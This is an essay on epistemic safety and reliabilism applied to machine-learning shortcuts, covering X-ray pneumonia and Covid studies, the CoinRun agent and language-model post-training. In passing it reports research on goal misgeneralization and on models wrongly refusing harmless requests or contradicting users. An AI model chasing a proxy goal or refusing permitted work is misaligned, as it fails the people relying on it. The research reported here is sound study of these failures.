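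Paulson (2023), in *First-Class and Coach-Class Knowledge*, observes that people are less sure about Henry than about standard Gettier cases, and argues that a true belief can be accidental to a degree. On this view, what Henry sees is a good reason for his belief, but he has a lesser kind of knowledge because it is false that things that look like barns around there are barns, as the background assumption has it. Paulson thinks that facts that would undermine a person's reasons explain such degrees better than safety does.

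Saul Kripke's variation on the case is also a problem for safety. Suppose some real barns are blue and others red, but all the façades are red. Mary sees a blue barn. Her belief that it is a blue barn is strongly safe, because there are no blue façades she could mistake for one, but her belief that it is a barn is not. So strong safety, like sensitivity, can imply that someone knows the more specific fact but not the more general one that follows from it. Weak safety has a different problem, because it would imply that Lottie knows her ticket has lost, since the ticket loses in the overwhelming majority of close worlds.

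In the Blue Bus case, a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. If a court blamed the largest company in every such case, it might be right about 80% of the time. But as Vandenburgh says, this statistic is not enough to end the inquiry, let alone to punish the company. Even if Blue Bus did cause the crash, another company could easily have caused it instead, and the court would have had the same evidence and reached the same conclusion. An eyewitness might be right no more than 80% of the time, but her report would normally depend on which bus she saw.

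### Temp and his helper

Pritchard's example of Temp shows that a belief can be safe and still seem accidentally right. Temp reads the temperature of a room from a thermometer that he doesn't know is broken. Its readings fluctuate at random within a certain range, but whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper uses the thermostat to make the room match the reading. Temp is always right, and he could not easily be wrong as long as the helper is at work.

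Still, Temp does not seem to know the temperature. Pritchard argues that the match runs in the wrong direction, because the room follows the thermometer when the thermometer should follow the room. He doesn't blame luck, since a success that somebody guarantees is hardly lucky. If the day had been colder, the helper would have turned up the heating and Temp's belief would have stayed the same. Truetemp's implant, by contrast, does respond to the room. Pritchard holds that Temp would meet any condition of this general sort, but that is open to question for sensitivity. If the thermometer had shown another figure, the room and the belief would have changed together, but if the helper had made a mistake, only the room would have changed.

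The man whose clock stopped at 8:14 is in a similar position. His belief about the time is unsafe if the 8:14 train could easily run late, but safe if the railway is so punctual that a delay is a remote possibility, even though his clock is still stopped.

In 2005 Pritchard tried to analyse knowledge by safety alone. Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* describes how Pritchard later added a second condition of equal weight, that the person's success must come from cognitive ability, an idea he shares with Greco and Sosa. The two conditions exclude different cases. Temp fails the ability condition, as does the man whose brain lesion makes him believe he has a brain lesion. Henry uses a real ability but fails the safety condition.

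Pritchard has since changed the safety part as well, so that it concerns only the risk of believing something false. If it also covered the risk of forming no belief, a cautious person who nearly withheld judgment would not count as knowing. Under the revised version, a diagnostic model that declined to answer for half of its X-rays could still give safe answers for the others.

### Yamada's five conditions

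Other philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. Guindon (2025), in *Luck and normative achievements*, argues this from within virtue epistemology, while Yamada gives a counterexample. Garrett, who works for a bank, plans to steal a little from every account and alter the computer system so that clients won't notice. On the morning of the theft he checks a lottery ticket on a whim, finds he has won the jackpot, and gives up the plan. A few hours later a client, Lucy, looks at her balance online and sees she has enough for the rent. Yamada thinks she knows this, because nothing is wrong with the system. But she could easily have been wrong, since Garrett nearly didn't check his ticket.

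Yamada concludes that knowledge requires neither sensitivity nor safety. He treats a way of forming beliefs as a rule, "if C, judge that P", and holds that a person is right by no accident at all when five things are true:

1. If C, then P.
2. If not P, then not C.
3. If the person believes P by this method, then C.
4. If not C, then the person does not believe P by this method.
5. The truth of 1 and 2 explains why the person uses the method.

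Lucy's rule is to believe the balance the bank's system shows. Garrett never touched the system, so it shows her actual balance, and Yamada counts the first two conditions as met. A defender of safety could reply that her belief is safe for the same reason. Yamada answers that this defender would have to ask separately whether the method is good and whether it is easy to misapply, and would then hold much the same view as his.

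Yamada denies that conditions 1 and 3 together amount to safety, or 2 and 4 to sensitivity, because everyday "if" statements concern what happens in nearby situations and cannot always be chained. For example, if the animal in a zoo's zebra pen were a cleverly painted mule, it would not be a zebra. If it were not a zebra, it would not look like one, since zoos do not normally paint mules. Chaining these statements gives the false conclusion that if the animal were a cleverly painted mule, it would not look like a zebra.

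On this account, the source of the accident in Henry's case depends on which rule he follows. If his rule is to judge that there is a barn when he sees a barn, the rule is sound, but the façades make it easy to misapply. If his rule is to judge that there is a barn whenever something looks like one, the rule is easy to follow but unsound in that area.

The fifth condition concerns people like Luke, who finds two scales at a gym that disagree about his weight. He tosses a coin and decides to trust the blue scale, which happens to be the accurate one. The scale responds to his weight and he reads it correctly, but Yamada denies that he knows his weight, because he is using a good scale by accident. The same condition seems to exclude Temp, who trusts the thermometer because thermometers usually work, which has nothing to do with why this one matches the room. The condition also makes the origin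 of a method relevant again, which brings back some of the difficulty about Swampman.

For a trained model, the fifth condition is perhaps too easy to meet. Training keeps a rule because it gives right answers on the examples, whichever feature the rule uses. At Hospital A, the marker rule would survive training because the marker appears with the disease there. But the rule may fail the first two conditions, which depend on how easily a healthy patient could have had an X-ray with a marker.

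### Reliable models that do not give knowledge

Vandenburgh applies safety to such models. He takes trusting a model to mean treating its output as sufficient reason for belief. If the model is more than 90% accurate where people use it, the resulting beliefs seem to be justified under process reliabilism. But if a Covid detector is right partly because of the space above a patient's shoulders, a doctor who relies on it is in much the same position as the court in the Blue Bus case. Vandenburgh adds that we may stop inquiring, or act on a belief, only when we know that it is true, so a model can be reliable enough to justify our beliefs even if we should not trust it.

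The last premise is the easiest to dispute. Doctors often act on probabilities, for instance when they start antibiotics before a laboratory has identified the infection. A reliabilist could accept that the doctor lacks knowledge but deny that she needs it.

Vandenburgh also describes a Covid detector that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy ones but mistakes SARS for Covid. Suppose it gives a positive result for every patient with either disease. In a hospital with 1,000 Covid patients and one SARS patient, fewer than one in 1,000 of these results is wrong. If there are 500 SARS patients instead, a third are wrong. The detector is the same in both cases, just as Henry's eyesight is the same among the façades. Vandenburgh argues that in a hospital where SARS is common, even the correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because each of those patients could easily have been a SARS patient.

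To explain this, he suggests that a possibility is close if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. This would make safety easier to measure, but it fits poorly with Pritchard's view of the lottery, because one winning ticket among millions would fall below any reasonable threshold. Which possibilities counted as close would also depend heavily on how we divided them up. If a model confused fifty rare diseases with Covid, and each accounted for 0.4% of its positive results, each might be too improbable to count as close, even though together they made a fifth of those results wrong.

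Vandenburgh gives two reasons why we can't measure how close two situations are by comparing their data, for example by averaging the pixel-by-pixel differences between two X-rays. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, little about the world would have changed, but the pixels would no longer line up and the measured distance could be large. Now suppose a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of one from a Covid patient. The distance between the two images is zero, but many things would have to change to turn a normal day at the hospital into one with this hack. A model can therefore give the same answer for every small change of pixels and still give unsafe answers.

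Closeness is also hard to judge when a model uses a correlate. A model might, for example, recognise gulls by the water around them. Vandenburgh calls even its correct answers unsafe, since it would also answer "gull" if a warbler were in the same place. But he acknowledges that animals and backgrounds are not independent. Warblers seldom sit on open water, so someone could argue that a warbler there is not a very close possibility.

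A model can use an irrelevant feature and still always be right. In Vandenburgh's example, a model has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant input *y*, which is either 0 or 1. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers "1" if *z* is greater than 0.5. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0 whatever *y* is. When *x* is 1, *z* is 1 or 1.3. The model is right in all four cases, although *y* affects its calculation and a method for finding influential inputs could reasonably pick out *y*. If we raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1.1, the calculation of *z* would be the same, but the model would be wrong whenever *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. Signs that a model uses an irrelevant feature are therefore a reason for suspicion, but they do not prove that its answers could easily have been wrong.

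Vandenburgh is similarly lenient about adversarial attacks, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image to fool a model. He says that people can be fooled too, and that an attack matters only if it is likely where the model is used. Nikolaj Pedersen discusses such errors in a talk called *Is AI Safe for Knowledge?* According to the abstract published by UC Irvine (2026), he argues that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge because they are unsafe.

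### Applying the conditions to language models

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, draw on Nozick, Sosa and Williamson to assess language models' recommendations that nobody can check against a known right answer. They ask a model to choose between two options, then ask again in four stages. They first repeat the question unchanged, then reorder the options or substitute equivalent wording, then make the situation more specific, and finally move to a broader or related one. A recommendation that changes in either of the first two stages gets the lowest of four grades, and one that never changes gets the highest.

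Six models were tested on 40 questions that experts had graded in advance or independently checked. The average grade never fell as the expected grade rose for any of the models, and a statistical test confirmed the trend for five. On another 100 questions, people tended to agree more on recommendations with higher grades, and this association was significant for six of seven models.

These results suggest that the grades measure something useful, though not quite safety. A safe belief has to be true in nearby situations, but this procedure checks only whether the recommendation stays the same, and the stopped clock would pass that check because its answer never changes. Vardi and Sedoc do distinguish support for a recommendation from its truth, which makes sense when nobody knows the truth. But agreement among people cannot fully make up for not knowing it, since people and models may share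 a mistake.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes it as epistemic luck when language models act correctly but give incorrect explanations. In Sosa's terms, the outputs are accurate but not apt. That conclusion seems premature, because a wrong explanation does not show that the action could easily have been wrong. Vardi and Sedoc note that a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its answer. Similarly, a chicken-sexer who gave a false account of his method could still be responding to features of the chick.

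Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, considers how information could reach and correct an answer. His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory might produce it with a calibrated instrument whose records and later checks can expose an error. A language model working from text alone might produce it because such figures are common in similar documents. Both could be right. Reynolds does not adopt Nozick's conditions, but his contrast raises the similar question of whether the figure would have been different if the sample had contained more lead.

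### Which cases a record has to include

If safety matters, a record's contents can matter more than its length. Ten thousand correct diagnoses from a hospital without SARS patients do not show how the Covid detector responds to SARS. Even if one patient in 1,000 has SARS, a random sample of 300 patients has about a 74% chance of including none. A record bears on safety only if it includes the nearby cases in which an error would occur, or a fair sample of them. If Henry checked behind every apparent barn in the area, he would soon find that many of his judgments were wrong. Nobody could have predicted this from his years of correct answers elsewhere, because those places had no façades.

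Even a record from the right place can't reveal some kinds of accident. Lucy's bank could have had accurate balances for decades, and nothing in those records would have shown how close Garrett came to altering them. Temp's record could cover every temperature the thermometer can show, without an error. It would then be good evidence that his beliefs are safe while the helper is there, but it would not show that the thermometer was broken. To find that out, someone would have to send the helper home for a day and compare the readings with the room's temperature again.

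## How training data lead a model to a correlate

A trained model can be right by coincidence even without a hidden helper like Temp's. The people who collect its training examples often include a coincidence without noticing, and the model then learns a rule that depends on it. Machine-learning researchers call a learned rule that relies on a correlate a shortcut.

### What training changes

In supervised learning, developers start with examples already labelled with the right answer, such as X-rays marked "ill" or "healthy". Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe the usual procedure in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. The developers assume that all the examples are random draws from one distribution, in which each kind of case occurs with a fixed frequency. They set some examples aside as a test set and use the rest to find a function that turns inputs into labels as accurately as possible.

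If the model is a neural network, this function is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. At first the weights are arbitrary and the answers are little better than guesses. The training program runs some examples through the formula and measures how far the outputs are from the labels. For each weight, it then works out whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the average error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. It repeats this many thousands of times.

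A model for Hospital A could have just two weights, one for the marker and one for the lesion. Suppose each feature counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability of illness. If both weights start at zero, every patient initially gets a probability of 50%. The first adjustment raises each weight in proportion to how often its feature agrees with the label minus how often it disagrees. This difference is 90 percentage points for the marker (95 minus 5) and 80 for the lesion (90 minus 10), so the marker's weight grows faster.

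If training continues until the error stops falling, the weights settle at about 2.94 for the marker (the natural logarithm of 95/5) and 2.20 for the lesion (the natural logarithm of 90/10). When the two features conflict, the model follows the marker and gives its answer a probability of about 68%. This probability is exactly right for Hospital A, where the marker is correct on 95 of the 140 films on which the features disagree.

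The disease causes the lesion directly, while the marker is there because of the hospital's room plan. The labels do not contain this information, so this calculation does not use it. Oh and Jin (2026) make the same point about testing in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. A model's reliability is calculated from how well its predictions agree with outcomes, not from the structure of the phenomenon.

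*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which the selection of training examples created a shortcut. The researchers kept only positive restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that did not, so every mention of ambiance in the 4,038 training reviews appeared in a positive review. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict a positive opinion whenever a review mentioned ambiance.

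A model could judge a review by what it says or by whether it mentions ambiance, and both rules give the same answer for every review in that training set. Bell and Wang (2026) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of training examples perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds. The data can favour one of the two rules only if they include a deciding case, in which the phenomenon and the correlate call for different answers. A review that complains about the ambiance would be such a case, but the filter had removed all such reviews.

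Shortcuts differ from overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new examples from the same source. Testing the model on examples not used in training will reveal overfitting but not the marker rule, because the films that Hospital A sets aside for testing come from the same rooms and carry the same markers.

### Why the correlate can win

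At Hospital A, the model relies on the marker because it predicts the label better than the lesion does. The model would rely on the marker even more if it matched the label on every training film. Once the marker's weight was large, the error on every film would be close to zero, and using the lesion could barely reduce it further. The lesion could then have very little influence on the model's answers, even if it were plainly visible on hundreds of films.

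A model can also come to rely on a correlate because it is easier to learn, even if it is the weaker predictor. A real network has to build its own features from thousands of pixels. A marker that is a bright letter, always in the same corner, is easy to detect, whereas lesions vary in size, shape and position and may look much like healthy tissue. Using the marker therefore starts to reduce the error sooner. After that, most of the remaining error comes from films on which the marker is misleading, and there may be few of those to learn from.

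Neural networks tend to settle on simple rules, which researchers call simplicity bias. Bell and Wang note that this bias can lead a model to treat trivial features of an image as relevant. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues built datasets in which a network could use either a simple feature or more complex ones. They found that networks could rely entirely on the simple feature, even when the complex ones predicted the label better.

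Simplicity bias can be useful. Simple rules often hold up well on new cases, and a preference for them may partly explain why large networks do not just memorise their examples. The bias causes trouble when the simplest rule that fits the examples depends on something other than the phenomenon. Developers may not notice that such a rule is available, since what is simple for a network can be something that people rarely look at, such as the exact brightness of an image's border.

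### Three meanings of "spurious"

Researchers often call the correlations behind shortcuts spurious, but they use the word in several ways. It can mean that an association arose by chance in a small sample. Suppose a hospital has only ten films, and each of 10,000 irrelevant features has a 50% chance of appearing on any given film. About ten of those features will match the labels on all ten films by chance. With 1,000 films, almost certainly none will. More data from the same source is therefore a good way to remove spurious correlations of this kind.

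In statistics, a correlation between two variables is also spurious if neither affects the other and a third affects both. Bell and Wang use the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Lighting up a beach with floodlights would not change the tide. However, the relationship is stable, so a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. More data would not make this correlation disappear, and someone who only wanted to predict tides would have no reason to remove it.

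Machine learning researchers mostly call a correlation spurious when they judge it unfit for their purpose. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers, the correlation was considered spurious because it would not hold in new data, in 104 because it was not relevant to the task, in 80 because using it could cause harm, and in 53 because a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one of these reasons.

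Each of these standards leaves a question unresolved. No correlation holds in every possible distribution, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely say which distributions they mean. What counts as relevant can depend on the available labels. For example, a photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, shows a person holding up a fish. The photograph is labelled "tench", and the person counts as background because ImageNet has no label for an angler. Limiting a model to what humans use is also questionable, because people differ in how they see, and a model might notice a real sign of disease that doctors have missed.

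The causal and practical meanings do not always match. The brightness of the night has no effect on the tides but is suitable for predicting them. The marker at Hospital A is an indirect effect of the disease, yet it is unsuitable for use in a hospital with a different room plan. A feature's suitability therefore depends mainly on whether whatever links it to the phenomenon will still be present where people use the model. Grote and colleagues point out that this is often hard to tell because causal knowledge of a subject is usually incomplete.

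### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In the best-known medical study of the problem, real hospitals differed much as Hospital A's rooms do. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

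The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen film with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on films from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals together, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana.

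The score of 0.931 was also higher than the same network's score at either hospital separately, which was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined score can be higher because many of the comparisons behind it are between an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy patient from NIH, and knowing which hospital a film came from is usually enough to get those comparisons right. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking films by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

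To test whether networks used a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia, researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals. They then trained a network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new films from these two hospitals | AUC on films from Indiana |
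|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the two hospitals it had learned from, but it did worse in Indiana whenever the rates at those two hospitals were unequal. Training strongly favored using the hospital as a predictor. In the most unequal groups, a rule based on the hospital alone would have an AUC of about 0.76, slightly better than the network trained on balanced data achieved by examining the films.

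Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. This network detected a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. The researchers showed this only for the hospital network, though other accounts sometimes attribute it to the pneumonia detectors. Even the hospital network did not need the token, since on average about 36 of a film's 49 regions were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. Its results show only that the films contained information about the hospital, and the five groups of patients are better evidence that the pneumonia detectors used it.

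The Indiana results are somewhat uncertain because only 39 of those films showed pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than networks trained on NIH films alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai films alone (0.756), though the margins of error overlap. So pooling the data may have helped the network detect pneumonia from the lungs a little better, even though it greatly inflated the internal score.

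Training and using a model at a single hospital might not solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with light and dark reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

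A shortcut might also work at every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model that looked for tubes could have an excellent record wherever doctors use this treatment. But it would miss patients who had just arrived in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

### Covid-19 and the source of the film

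When the Covid-19 pandemic began, hospitals had few X-rays of the disease to share, so several research teams combined Covid X-rays from one source with X-rays of healthy people from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated what models learned from such data.

Their first dataset resembled the ones those teams had used. It combined 112,120 films from NIH, none showing Covid, with 408 films that volunteers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, 312 of them from Covid patients. Labelling every film from the second source "Covid" and every NIH film "no Covid" would be wrong for only 96 of the 112,528 films. Janizek explains in an article published by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a model trained on data like these can simply learn to recognise the datasets.

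The second dataset looked safer, because both parts came from the region of Valencia in Spain. A single hospital supplied 96,270 X-rays without Covid, and the regional hospital system supplied 1,596 X-rays from Covid patients. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on new X-rays from both.

| Training data | AUC on new films from the same dataset | AUC on films from the other dataset |
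|---|---|---|
| NIH and online sources | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) when they were tested on the other dataset. The Valencia data were no safer, apparently because the two Spanish collections came from different periods and only partly from the same hospitals.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. The simpler models they tried, which might have avoided the shortcut, had the same problem. The labels might also have meant different things, since some Covid patients have normal-looking lungs, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients whose films a radiologist had judged to show signs of Covid.

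X-rays usually carry a small letter or token, called a laterality marker, that shows which side is left or right, and its style differed between the sources. The researchers then swapped the markers on two films, one from a patient with Covid and one from a patient without it. For the patient without Covid, the network's estimated probability of the disease rose from about one in a million to roughly 50%. For the patient with Covid, it fell from above 99.99% to about 99%. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size.

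In another edit, they moved the shoulders in a healthy patient's film up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in Covid films. The probability of Covid that the network assigned rose from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. Shoulder position is the feature in Vandenburgh's example of the hospital's Covid detector.

These edits show that the markers and the shoulders can influence the answer, but not how often they decide it. The network still classified the patient in the shoulder example as healthy and the Covid film with the wrong marker as Covid. DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the markers between two other films. An analysis of the network had not identified these markers as important, and swapping them hardly changed the answers. They also found signs that the networks made some use of real changes in the lungs. Their conclusion that only a minority of the performance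 came from signs of disease is therefore plausible, but they estimated this from several kinds of evidence and did not measure it directly.

### The coin at the end of the level

A shortcut can affect what a system does as well as how it labels things. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and sometimes receives a reward, a number that the developers choose to represent success. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin.

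In every training level the coin was at the far right-hand end, so an agent that headed for the coin and an agent that ran to the end of the level would have earned the same rewards. In tests with the coin elsewhere, the trained agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles skilfully, so it had learned to play the game well, but it was heading for the place where the coin had always been in training.

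The coin was on the screen throughout training, just as the lesions were on Hospital A's films. Running right is probably also easier to learn, since the direction is the same on every level. The agent missed the coin less often when the researchers placed it at random in some of the training levels, where running right no longer always led to the coin.

### Shortcuts in language models

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Then, in post-training, developers use much smaller sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, write code and so on. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that these smaller sets often teach a model to respond to incidental features of a request.

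Researchers traced several such cases in Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published all of the model's training data. The post-training data include about 250 questions with a false assumption, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, each with an answer that rejects it. The model should have learned to reject false claims, but it also learned to reject true claims in questions of the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had.

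To check that the examples were the cause, Murray and colleagues trained further versions of the model on different mixtures. The model denied true claims less often when they removed some of the questions with false assumptions, and also when they added similar questions that were about real inventions and had ordinary answers. All these versions still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect. The comparison between the five groups of patients in the study of pneumonia at three hospital systems is convincing for the same reason.

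Tülu 3 also learned a shortcut involving formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in one set of programming exercises. The finished model sometimes answers a formally worded question about language by writing computer code. A third shortcut affected its mathematics. Many training problems written in LaTeX, a typesetting format, came with answers that used mathematical software. Tülu 3 has no access to that software, but when Murray and colleagues rewrote ordinary problems in LaTeX, the number of answers written as if it had used the software rose by about 50%, and its accuracy fell.

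The same study found similar behaviour in commercial models released in late 2025. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Outsiders cannot inspect these models' training data, so the explanation is less certain than it is for Tülu 3.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that a model can use the grammar of a sentence as a cue to its topic. They trained OLMo-2, another open model, further on facts such as which country a place is in. Each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern, and the wording was otherwise neutral. The largest version they tested got 94% of the facts right in the familiar pattern, but only 40% when the same questions used another topic's pattern. When they kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still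 gave the original answer 93% of the time. Because they built this correlation into the data, the experiment shows that the model can learn such a shortcut, but not how often such correlations occur in ordinary training data.

Models that combine text with images or sound can rely too heavily on the text. *Words Speak Louder* (2026) reports tests of systems built on five small language models, using video clips in which a transcript of the speech conflicts with other evidence, such as the speaker's face or voice. The systems followed the transcript in 53% to 65% of these clips. When the researchers removed the transcript, the systems got 63% to 73% of the same clips right, so they could use the pictures and sound but often followed the text instead.

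### What scale and broader data have changed

Larger models have not reliably avoided these shortcuts in the size ranges that researchers have compared. In the experiment with grammatical patterns, the accuracy of OLMo-2 models with about 1, 7 and 13 billion weights fell by 51, 41 and 54 percentage points, respectively, when the pattern was unfamiliar. In *Words Speak Louder*, a model with 3 billion weights solved 160 of 620 difficult clips, and a version with 7 billion did slightly better, solving 178. All these models are small compared with the best current ones, and Shaib and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before they answer.

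Results for the large commercial models are mixed. Murray and colleagues ran an automated search for requests that would trigger a behaviour in the wrong context, and counted how many of the 75 worst results for each model were real failures. For wrongly contradicting the user, the figure was 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from the same company. For wrongly refusing a harmless request, the figures were 100% and 1%. But for focusing on a technical task and ignoring the user's distress, they were 12% for Haiku and 39% for Opus. Because the search targeted failures, these percentages do not measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. The two models may differ in training data as well as size.

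The effect of broader data depends on the new examples. If Hospital A collected 100,000 films instead of 1,000 but kept its room plan, training would settle on the same two weights, only more precisely. Examples from a new source can even make the problem worse. When Zech and colleagues added a second hospital with a different rate of pneumonia, the hospital itself became a useful clue, which it could not have been in data from one hospital. Questions about real inventions helped Tülu 3, and levels with the coin in a different place helped the CoinRun agent, because the shortcut gave the wrong answer in these examples.

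Hospital A could do something similar by assigning patients to its X-ray rooms at random while it collected training films. The marker would then appear as often on films of healthy patients as on those of ill patients, and training would give it a weight of zero. But the hospital would do this only if someone had realised that the rooms mattered. At Mount Sinai, the research team did not know about the reversed emergency films until after a network had learned to tell the two departments apart.

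## Reliability in one context and in another

Suppose Hospital A never randomises its rooms and keeps using the marker model. Its staff could truthfully say that the model is 95% reliable. At a hospital with a different room plan, the model might be only 50% or even 5% reliable, although it would process every film in exactly the same way. The reliability of a process therefore depends on the range of cases it is applied to. Epistemologists had already met this difficulty with ordinary human beliefs, where even the process is hard to identify.

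### One belief and many processes

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman named Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree close by, and believes that there is a maple near the house. She has good eyesight and knows the common trees, so her belief is surely justified. A reliabilist would say this is because a reliable process produced it. But only a general type of process has a success rate, and the chain of events behind her belief belongs to endlessly many types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable. Judging that a tree is a maple because its leaves look like maple leaves is probably more so. Identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction is very unreliable, and Smith's process also belongs to this type, because the window pane is a solid obstruction.

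The generality problem is how to choose the type whose reliability matters. Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a principle, since anyone can pick a suitable type for each belief after deciding whether the belief is justified. They compare this to explaining every horse race by saying that the winner was the suitable type of horse. A solution must also give plausible verdicts and remain a form of reliabilism. Someone who recognised only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would get plausible verdicts, but only by relying on a theory other than reliabilism.

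Everyday categories are too broad to meet these requirements. A hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Habits of mind also fail to meet them, because Smith may use several at once when she identifies the maple and none when she happens to notice a cardinal on a branch. The sciences offer too many types, because the same event is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process. Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

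They distinguish this from a second task, specifying which situations count towards a type's success rate. For their own purposes they adopt William Alston's suggestion that a type is reliable if most of the beliefs it would produce are true across many different situations "of the sort we typically encounter". The second task is the harder one for a trained model, because the films a doctor typically encounters at one hospital may differ from those at the next.

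### How wide the range should be

According to Grote and colleagues, the philosopher Buijsman uses machine learning to argue that an output needs to be reliable only in a local range of circumstances, determined by a measure of similarity. He imagines a person who cannot see a picture and believes what a computer vision model reports about it. If the model scored above 90% in testing and reports a dog, the person seems justified in believing that the picture shows a dog.

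Over all possible inputs, though, the model is very unreliable. Most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless, and vision models usually have no way to answer "nonsense". Limiting the range to realistic pictures does not solve the problem. Buijsman cites a 2019 experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, in which a model recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses. It classified a tilted motor scooter as a parachute and an overturned fire truck as a bobsled. Reliability can also change over time. Programs that forecast demand for products worked well until the Covid-19 pandemic changed what people bought. Buijsman concludes that if people can get justified beliefs from such models at all, reliability must be judged over a narrower range than all realistic inputs.

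Buijsman argues that most proposed solutions to the generality problem do not let us get the same result by describing the process more narrowly, for instance as "believing this model about upright vehicles". Comesaña would classify the process by the person's evidence, which is always that the model gave a certain answer. Lyons would classify it by the steps in the person's thinking, which are the same for an upright scooter and a tilted one. James Beebe's proposal does allow narrower types, because it divides a process by every factor that affects its success rate. But this division can continue until one type contains only true beliefs and another only false ones, and a belief then counts as reliably formed whenever it is true and only then.

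David Henderson and Terence Horgan think a justified belief must come from a process that is reliable across a much wider range of possible worlds. They imagine two people in an area full of fake barns, where by chance every yellow building is a real barn. Athena has long experience of barns and judges by their general appearance, so she often mistakes the fakes for real ones. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now takes every yellow building for a barn. She is nearly always right in this area, but only Athena's beliefs seem justified. Henderson and Horgan explain this by pointing out that Athena's process is reliable across a wide range of possible worlds.

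Peter Graham objects that ordinary perception often fails this test. Some birds recognise their mates by beak colour, which works in their own habitat but would not work everywhere. He thinks Fortuna's problem is that her success is lucky, and that a process only needs to be non-accidentally reliable in normal conditions. Buijsman agrees that the reliability must not be accidental, but doubts that "normal" picks out the right cases. Some programs that classify faces by gender have been right about 99% of the time for white men and as little as 65% of the time for another group. All these faces are normal, yet he thinks a user may be justified in believing the program about a white man but not about someone from the other group.

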